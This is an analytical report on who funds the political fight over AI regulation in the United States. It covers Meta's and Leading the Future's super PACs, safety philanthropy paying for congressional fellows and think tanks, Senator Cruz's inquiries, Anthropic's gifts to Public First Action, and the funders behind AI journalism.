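Meta's main defense is that regulation threatens California's economy. When it announced the first committee, a spokesperson told Fox Business (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*) that Sacramento's approach "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger the state's lead in technology. According to CIO Dive, Meta justified the national committee by citing the more than 1,100 AI-related bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025.

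This argument is strongest for rules tied to a place. If California makes data centers expensive, a company can build them in Texas. The argument is weaker for SB 53, because a developer that moves its office out of the state must still comply if it does business there. Only a handful of the 1,100 bills would have regulated catastrophic risks.

### AI safety, data centers and children

Meta has more at stake in bills on privacy, data centers and children, and in any stricter AI laws that might follow, than in SB 53. That law's modest duties and fines can hardly explain $65 million in election spending.

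News coverage seldom separated these subjects. Early stories in Axios, Fox Business and the Washington Examiner presented the committees as a response to AI regulation in general. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* used a law protecting actors' digital likenesses as an example of such regulation, though that law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. By the fall of 2026, reporters were paying more attention to data centers, unions and the contest between moderate and progressive Democrats. In Texas, the Tribune linked Meta's spending to a dispute over how the company's data center campuses there affect scarce water.

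None of those outlets' headlines about Meta's committees mentions children, although the company had good reason to worry about laws protecting them. In August 2025, the month the California committee became public, Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. That October, Newsom signed a law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots and vetoed a stricter bill on children's access to them. Such rules regulate AI, so a candidate Meta considers "friendly to AI" may oppose them, whatever their views on catastrophic risk.

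The committees haven't said publicly which of these bills mattered most to Meta. The legislators Meta helped elect don't take office until December 7, 2026, so they have no voting record in Sacramento yet.

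## Scrutiny of safety philanthropy, from fellowships to the White House

Reporters began investigating the money behind AI safety advocacy almost two years before Meta and Leading the Future set up their super PACs. On October 13, 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies whose salaries Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded. Senators and activists later built on Bordelon's findings, sometimes carelessly.

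### The Horizon fellows

A congressional fellow works for a lawmaker or committee, usually for a year or two, while an outside group pays the salary. Lawmakers accept the help because their staff budgets are tight and few of their aides know much about technology. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Bordelon wrote that in 2022 Open Philanthropy "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places such fellows. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became Horizon's first group. It would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent on the fellows since.

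By October 2023, Horizon had more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a license to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for two congressional committees, for the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks that advise the government.

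Critics told Bordelon that donors who shared one view of AI's risks were supplying the people who would help write the rules. Open Philanthropy worried that AI could threaten human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this focus would lead lawmakers to neglect problems AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had co-written the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, complained that "it's all kind of hidden."

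Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had close ties to two companies that the new laws would regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and a senior officer of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

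Moskovitz replied that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the board member had no financial stake in Anthropic. These answers weaken the suggestion that the donors wanted to get rich from regulation, but some conflict remains, since a donor may want a company he trusts to do well even if he keeps none of the profit.

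Raji also argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Levine said rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare start-ups. California's and New York's later laws work roughly as he described, but neither includes a requirement nearly as heavy as a license.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not select applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer them to particular offices. Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that partly contradicts this. It said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," though it also promised "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. The early program evidently looked for people interested in its donor's subject, so its fellows were more likely to agree with the donor.

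### Evidence of influence

Bordelon had good evidence that the fellows had access. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would take part in "drafting legislation," and photographs showed at least two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. He had much weaker evidence that they changed policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow was working mainly on biotechnology. Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written or any senator who had changed position, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

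The case for influence is stronger at the think tanks, which also received far more money. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million that May for biosecurity. The four grants total $112.5 million, more than 35 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

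In the month of the first RAND grant, RAND senior scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at another philanthropic network. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that Alstott wanted secrecy because the document was unfinished.

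That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarizes the story and quotes RAND's reply that its job is to research important topics and share the results. RAND acknowledged making early recommendations for some provisions, but Bordelon's sources described a larger role that included "substantial" written drafts.

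A think tank with millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy therefore helped shape a major federal policy. It is less clear whether the grants changed its advice. RAND says its rules prevent donors from influencing its conclusions. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Alstott were both associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and time can do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. The two men might well have recommended the same things without the grants, although the money let them hire more people to work on the subject. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

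### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Less than two months after his first story, Bordelon applied the same test to industry, reporting in December 2023 that five technology companies were helping to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has placed fellows in government for 50 years, ran the program. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) traced the idea to Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Mundie suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, then asked friends who ran technology companies to help fund it. The fellows were in their offices by October.

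| | Horizon's AI fellows | AAAS's rapid-response AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Number in late 2023 | More than a dozen | Six |
| Money | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for the first group | About 35 percent from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Placements | Senate and House offices and committees, three federal departments, think tanks | Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly; the Senate Banking Committee |
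| Who chose the fellows | Horizon; Open Philanthropy denied an active role | AAAS; the companies denied any role |

AAAS did not publish the program's total cost. If each fellow cost about $150,000, the companies' share would have been a little over $300,000, roughly a tenth of Open Philanthropy's first commitment to Horizon. Safety money thus paid for more fellows in more parts of government, but the companies had a more direct conflict of interest, because the bills under discussion would have regulated their products.

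Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help start its program, and both Heinrich and Rounds took a fellow from each program. Their offices therefore had fellows backed by different donors, which complicates the claim that outside money decides what a fellow thinks.

Both programs also defended themselves in nearly the same way, saying that donors did not pick fellows or offices and that Congress lacked expertise. Stretton criticized AAAS as harshly as he had Horizon, comparing its program to large banks paying staff on the Banking Committee. TechCongress, another fellowship program, had by then stopped taking corporate money and avoided recruiting people who wanted to work on only one technology. The two newer programs could have adopted the same recruiting rule, but each had been built around particular subjects.

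Press reaction to the two stories was fairly balanced. Fortune (2023) treated the Horizon story as a reminder of how easily special interests can influence the government, but also noted that the technology companies' lobbying budgets were much larger. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* picked up the AAAS story and reported concerns that the companies wanted to control the debate over regulation. Later attention in Washington focused more on the safety donors. The Washington Examiner published another investigation of an effective altruism-linked fellowship program in November 2025, and one of donors' grants to journalism eight days later.

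### Letters from Congress

The first congressional letter came from both parties. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had told the House Science Committee on November 2, 2023, that NIST meant to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. It had not announced a competition. On December 14, six members of the committee wrote to object. They warned that AI safety researchers often "hide behind secrecy" and asked NIST to hold them to the usual scientific standards.

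The letter named neither group. Two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, and the lawmakers criticized in their footnotes a RAND report that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions. The lawmakers' complaint would apply no matter who funded RAND, since an open competition is a reasonable demand for any public grant.

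*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers. They include Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the main House bill to preempt state safety laws, and Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First Action later supported. Doubts about how the government chose its safety researchers did not predict a lawmaker's later position on AI safety regulation.

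In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took a more partisan approach when he asked four federal agencies about staff whose salaries came from outside groups. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) makes a fair point about transparency. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for people on loan to federal agencies, but the agencies don't have to report those loans to the government's personnel office. As a result, the public has no central list of these people, where they work and who pays them.

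Despite that title, Cruz used Moskovitz as his example in his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published. Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside. But Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, and his foundation is not an AI company. The inquiry covered executive agencies, so it left out AAAS's Senate fellows, whom AI companies had helped to pay.

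Cruz made a similar mistake in September, when he wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the Biden order. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company funded Open Philanthropy, which had itself given OpenAI the $30 million grant. Cruz also wrote that Matheny belonged to the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Matheny had joined it in September 2023 but, according to Anthropic, left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

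Other parts of the letter were better founded. Cruz was right that Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and Horizon, that Horizon placed fellows at RAND, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. He added that the Biden order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel the month before. The overlap suggests influence, though officials could have reached the same ideas on their own. Cruz put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million, close to Bordelon's $15.5 million, but they were probably not counting the same grants. Cruz's footnotes cite two grants for "emerging technology," while Bordelon's total includes one for biosecurity.

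Cruz then devoted much of the letter to RAND's government contracts on disinformation, which have little to do with AI safety donors. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests, including one for records of meetings. Cruz set a deadline of September 27, but as a member of the Senate minority he could not issue a subpoena by himself.

In November 2024 Cruz told the Justice Department that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law applies to people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign government, organization or person. Cruz's letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) showed that the centre was active in American politics. The centre had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington,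 and it was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

Cruz offered less evidence that anyone abroad was directing the work. He cited the centre's British leadership, its "virtual office" in New York and its joint research with the British institute, but no payment or instruction from the British government. He did not discuss the centre's donors, although Open Philanthropy, an American organization, had long been among the largest. According to FedScoop, he asked the Justice Department whether the centre had registered. Cruz's letters have led to no public finding against RAND or the centre.

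### The $43 billion total

The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, made a far larger claim in its late April 2026 report, *The $43 Billion Machine*. The report describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that "has already deployed $5.9 billion" and committed another $37.8 billion. The group's own *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* credits the report with having "meaningfully moved the conversation on the right."

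About 86 percent of the total, $37.8 billion, is money that nobody has given away. That figure had appeared a month earlier in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8 percent of the company, which investors had valued at $380 billion in February. Eighty percent of such a stake is worth roughly $5.4 billion, and seven times that is $37.8 billion.

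That was a reasonable estimate of what the pledges might be worth, but it is not a political budget. The founders mostly hold shares, not cash. If Anthropic's value doubled, the "machine" would grow to about $81 billion without anyone giving any money, and if Anthropic's value collapsed, most of the "machine" would disappear. The pledges are voluntary and don't commit the money to AI policy. Transformer expected some to reach AI safety groups and political campaigns, but thought much could go to unrelated causes such as malaria prevention.

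The $5.9 billion is closer to real spending, but it also combines different causes. It apparently includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and animal welfare, and Bull Moose's summary doesn't say how much of that went to AI. For comparison, Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism*, itself hostile to the movement, reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025. At that rate, giving $5.9 billion would take nearly five years, so the figure is plausible for all of the network's giving over several years but much too high for AI regulation alone.

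Bull Moose also counts $611 million in political donations. That total includes gifts from Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and has long supported Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI safety. It also includes gifts from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX and once a leading donor to effective altruist causes. His fortune collapsed in 2022, before any of the state safety bills existed.

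The group describes its figures inconsistently. Its summary says that 99.8 percent of the $611 million went to Democrats, but in the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti applies that percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board members and employees. Bankman-Fried said after FTX failed that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats, so the summary's claim can at best describe donations on the public record. Buzzetti also wrote that the network had spent the whole $6 billion supporting "Democrats and left-wing causes," although that total includes money for bed nets for African children.

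Some of the group's concerns still hold despite these errors. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies too large a share of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. If Anthropic's founders and staff become the next large donors, many groups that judge the company's safety could come to depend on its success. Bull Moose asked for more public information about fellowships and nonprofits that pass money along, a request that would make sense for both sides. Neither the report's summary nor its press release names the donors who paid for it.

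### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026 the Trump administration made the movement a political target. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for slower AI development. On September 14 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax." A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's technology research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian," according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

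*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described these posts as part of a coordinated effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Trump's adviser David Sacks made the argument about money, saying that groups linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

On September 15, Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which relayed critics' accusation that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" and reported that Coefficient Giving was considering $1 billion in AI funding. Donors on that scale deserve scrutiny, but their grants can't explain why Altman and Musk, who don't depend on Moskovitz, were asking for a slowdown that same week.

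The next week a memo criticizing the movement began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy and reported that an outside political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The adviser also pointed to Daniela Amodei and her marriage to Karnofsky, under the heading "The Anthropic knot." Most of the other material Curi and Caputo described was about cultural topics, including abortion, veganism and shrimp, and the adviser did not tie it directly to Dario Amodei.

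The connections were real, and Bordelon had reported several of them three years earlier. But Amodei did not found the movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to two Oxford philosophers in 2009. Anthropic's leaders have played down their links to it, and Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Yet Transformer found that her brother had publicly signed the movement's pledge to give away at least 10 percent of his income, and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of its conferences in early 2026.

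Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded for the funders that month by saying philanthropy should pay for safeguards because government moves slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. He added that about half of the $2 billion his organization would give in 2026 was going to global health charities, and that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

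## Anthropic, Public First and the safety side's election money

Grants to fellows and think tanks can influence what lawmakers hear about AI, but they can't buy campaign ads. The safety side had no election fund to match Leading the Future until November 2025, when two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network. In a press release quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, they promised to support candidates of both parties against people who "aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation." They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

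The founders did not publish a list of backers. Gizmodo, relying on a New York Times report, named three wealthy people who seemed to be involved: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organizations were funding the effort.

### A nonprofit and three super PACs

The network's parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, collects gifts from individuals and passes most of the money to the other two.

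Transformer's campaign finance tracker shows that Jobs and Democracy had made $18.5 million in independent expenditures by December 1, 2026, including about $15 million for Alex Bores. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows $7.9 million spent on the Republican side to support eight candidates and oppose two.

### Anthropic's $40 million

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. It said the two organizations shared four aims: making developers disclose more about their models, opposing preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards, controlling exports of AI chips, and regulating AI's use in biological weapons and cyberattacks. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing groups. The announcement mentioned no limit on using the money in campaigns.

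Reporters assumed that Anthropic's gift could be used to influence federal elections. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reflects how most of them understood it. Two months later Transformer, which had made the same assumption, asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories.

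The mistake probably helped Public First Action. Politicians and donors thought one of the richest AI companies was ready to pay for ads against Leading the Future, which could encourage them without Anthropic spending anything on the campaigns. Anthropic could have prevented the mistake with one sentence in February. The condition may also have been a legal precaution, because a company covered by the contractor ban could not have paid for election ads anyway. The same ban raised questions about Perplexity's gift to Leading the Future.

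Anthropic gave the nonprofit another $20 million on July 21 (Anthropic, 2026). This time it stated the condition and described it more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office." It did not explain why its earlier statement had mentioned only federal elections.

Many accounts still do not clearly distinguish Anthropic's gifts from the super PACs' funds. *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About* (Houghtaling, September 2026) described super PACs "backed by AI giant Anthropic" that were spending on a House race. Citation Needed's *Public First* calls the whole network "funded chiefly" by the company.

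Anthropic employees have paid for election spending directly. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC on May 4. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the committee could use the money for or against candidates. Between June 8 and June 11, four other Anthropic employees gave the committee about $2.15 million. On June 12, the committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on Bores's primary. The donors' names appeared in a filing in mid-July, about three weeks after the primary.

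Amodei's gift deserves the same treatment as Greg Brockman's, since both men lead AI companies and gave personally to super PACs. But the amounts are very different. Brockman and his wife supplied about a third of the money behind Leading the Future, while Amodei supplied about 3 percent of what the Public First super PACs raised from outside the network through September. He and other Anthropic employees together supplied about 11 percent.

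### The donors behind the nonprofit

If Anthropic's company money could not go to campaigns, the money had to come from other donors. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated how much of that money came from undisclosed donors.

Citation Needed lists seven payments from the nonprofit to its super PACs through the end of March, one of $50,000 in December and six in February of between $350,000 and $1.5 million. They total $5.55 million; Transformer puts the figure at at least $5.5 million. Super PACs exist to influence elections, and the nonprofit could not use Anthropic's $20 million for that purpose. Anthropic was the only donor whose gift to the nonprofit was public, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors whom voters could not identify.

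The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if Public First Action obeyed the condition. If it did not, some of the $5.5 million could have come from Anthropic, which would be a more serious problem for both organizations.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Its largest named individual donor at the time was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard." Such arrangements are common in Washington, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer, which itself gets money from safety donors, called the arrangement ironic.

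Later filings showed a much larger amount. The table shows the sources of the three super PACs' money through September 30, 2026, according to Transformer's tracker.

| Super PAC | Public First Action | Named individuals | Public First super PAC | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $1.0 million | $3.9 million | – | $4.9 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $0.2 million | $4.05 million | $20.7 million |
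| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | $8.4 million |

The payments listed for Jobs and Democracy fall about $1 million short of its reported total. Excluding transfers among them, the three super PACs raised about $29.7 million, $24.3 million of it from the nonprofit. Transformer's method therefore now gives a figure more than four times as large, and about four-fifths of the network's super PAC money has no publicly named donor. The new filings named more individuals, including Amodei and employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, but their gifts were small by comparison.

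Leading the Future's super PACs take money directly from named donors, so its election money is more transparent than that of Public First, the safety side's main network. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors, and neither does Public First Action. But when Transformer compared the groups in April, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit it found sending money to super PACs.

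### Two million dollars through Latino Victory Fund

Public First Action also paid for campaign ads through a group outside its network. In June 2026 it gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC founded to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million supporting Manny Rutinel in a Democratic House primary in Colorado and $1 million opposing his opponent, Shannon Bird. Rutinel, a state legislator, had sponsored Colorado's AI law and a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

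The ads that Transformer found were about immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Rutinel won on June 30. Voters could not have known about the AI money because Latino Victory Fund didn't have to report it until July. Transformer first reported the story the day after the vote, in *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

A Public First spokesperson confirmed the payment and said that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads. The arrangement was legal. Transformer described the tactic, without naming the groups, to Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, who compared it to "pop up" super PACs that form just before an election so that their donors stay hidden until afterward. Leading the Future's late committee in South Carolina, Building the Future, used the same gap in the reporting schedule. Public First had been more open when it supported Scott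 Wiener's run for Congress through an outside super PAC, and that payment became public well before election day.

Public First may have had ordinary reasons to use Latino Victory Fund. About 40 percent of the district's residents are Latino, and Ports said such groups can be better at getting supporters to vote. The New York Times had reported that the Democrats' main House super PAC was discouraging AI groups from spending in that race, which would have given Public First reasons to help Rutinel and to do so quietly.

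### What a condition on money can do

Money is interchangeable, so a condition on one gift doesn't always change how an organization spends its money overall. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $15 million on public education and $15 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can pay for all its education work with the new money and move its own $15 million to elections, doubling its election budget while still meeting the company's condition.

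The condition would matter more if the other donors had given only for elections, or if Public First Action used the gift for education work it would not otherwise have done. The nonprofit did expand its education work, announcing a $15 million project on July 17 to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But Public First Action hasn't shown whose money pays for the project or what it would have done without Anthropic's gift.

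Public First Action probably didn't need Anthropic's money for its payments to super PACs. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, so as much as $60 million of the $80 million came from others. That is more than twice what the nonprofit had given super PACs by the end of September, even counting the $2 million for Latino Victory Fund. However, the $80 million is the group's own figure, and the FEC's page on the nonprofit, *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC*, shows no contributors to check it against.

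Anthropic's gifts may still increase election spending indirectly. Under the tax rules, politics should make up less than half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, so each dollar Public First Action spends on education lets it spend nearly a dollar of other donors' money on elections. To give $26 million to super PACs, it has to spend more than $26 million on other things, which Anthropic's $40 million could cover.

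Educating the public is also hard to separate from helping a candidate. Public First Action ran an ad that told voters "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged them to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't ask anyone to vote for Gottheimer, it does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, though a voter might not notice the difference. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for the ad.

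### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of Anthropic say its support for regulation is meant to hold back competitors. In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Both had a stake in the argument, since Sacks wanted to override state AI laws and Meta had released open models that competed with Anthropic's closed ones. But critics of the industry share the suspicion. Citation Needed reports the charge on its page about Public First, and Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI," a small set of donors with a clear interest in how AI is regulated.

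Anthropic answered in its February announcement that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." It also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers, and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

The second part of this answer is stronger than the first. A rule that burdens Anthropic can still help it by burdening a rival more. But California's and New York's laws mostly exempt small developers, so they can do little to protect Anthropic from start-ups. Its largest American competitors, OpenAI and Google, can also afford to comply. Anthropic also asked for weaker enforcement of SB 1047, which would be odd for a company that wanted the heaviest possible rules for everyone.

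The charge is stronger against what Anthropic now wants. In July it said transparency was no longer enough and called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, strong security and a government power to slow or block dangerous models. A company that already has large safety and security teams could meet those demands more easily than a smaller developer of advanced models. Anthropic also asked for tighter limits on chip exports and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. Those measures would directly hinder Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with Claude. But many people with no stake in Anthropic accept the national security case for them. The power to block models could also be used against Anthropic's own. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check each proposal closely, but it doesn't determine whether the proposal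 is wise.

### Tech workers, a crypto billionaire and the $48 million total

Several smaller groups with differing aims joined the safety side during 2026. The Guardrails Alliance launched in June with money from technology employees, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). By October it had raised $11.7 million. Like Public First, it combines a super PAC with a 501(c)(4).

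Public First mostly supports candidates, but the Guardrails Alliance tries to defeat politicians whom the AI industry backs. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the alliance targeted both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, describes a letter in which Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety rules. Critics object when Leading the Future makes much the same threat. Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their own party could elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

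Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire who also spent heavily on California's legislature, funds the super PAC You Can Push Back. The PAC helped Bores and had also spent more than $976,000 on Rutinel by the end of Rutinel's primary. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street gave to another group, Dream NYC. A government accountability group said Dream NYC's close ties to Bores's campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer.

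*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a group run by Democratic operatives, announced $4 million in spending in October. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) separates Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance from the AI safety movement and calls them "AI Populists," because they care more about who controls AI than about whether the technology itself is catastrophic.

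News reports usually add these groups together. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on October 14 that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. The total includes the Guardrails Alliance's money and donations from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Curi gives the amount the alliance had raised rather than spent, so some of the $48 million may not have reached a race by then. The total can't include Anthropic's $40 million, because Public First's two party super PACs alone had already spent nearly $28 million.

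Gage's figure is narrower and covers only super PACs' independent expenditures through November 6. She counts $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. Her industry figure is almost $10 million below the $37.6 million that Molly White's tracker later showed for the Leading the Future network alone, so the safety side's lead was probably much smaller than in her count. Neither total includes Meta's spending on state races.

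## Who pays the investigators

Many of the reporters and watchdog groups that traced this money also depend on donors, and each side brings that up when it wants the public to disregard a finding. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked AI safety advocates, often by saying that donors had bought the public's concern. He found that accounts tied to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the White House did much to spread these attacks, but conceded that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism. Because Johnston found the accounts by searching for the attacks, his method can show who repeated them most but not how many ordinary users agreed.

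### The Tarbell Center

Safety donors pay for AI reporting at major newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began in 2022. According to Tarbell's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work at a newsroom from September through May. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian, The Verge and NBC News. Tarbell pays each fellow up to $70,000, so the newsroom gets a reporter at little cost. The center also publishes Transformer, the source of many findings about both sides' election money.

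Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in gifts to Tarbell from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving gave 89 percent of the total, or $23.1 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, gave $2.1 million. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1 percent.

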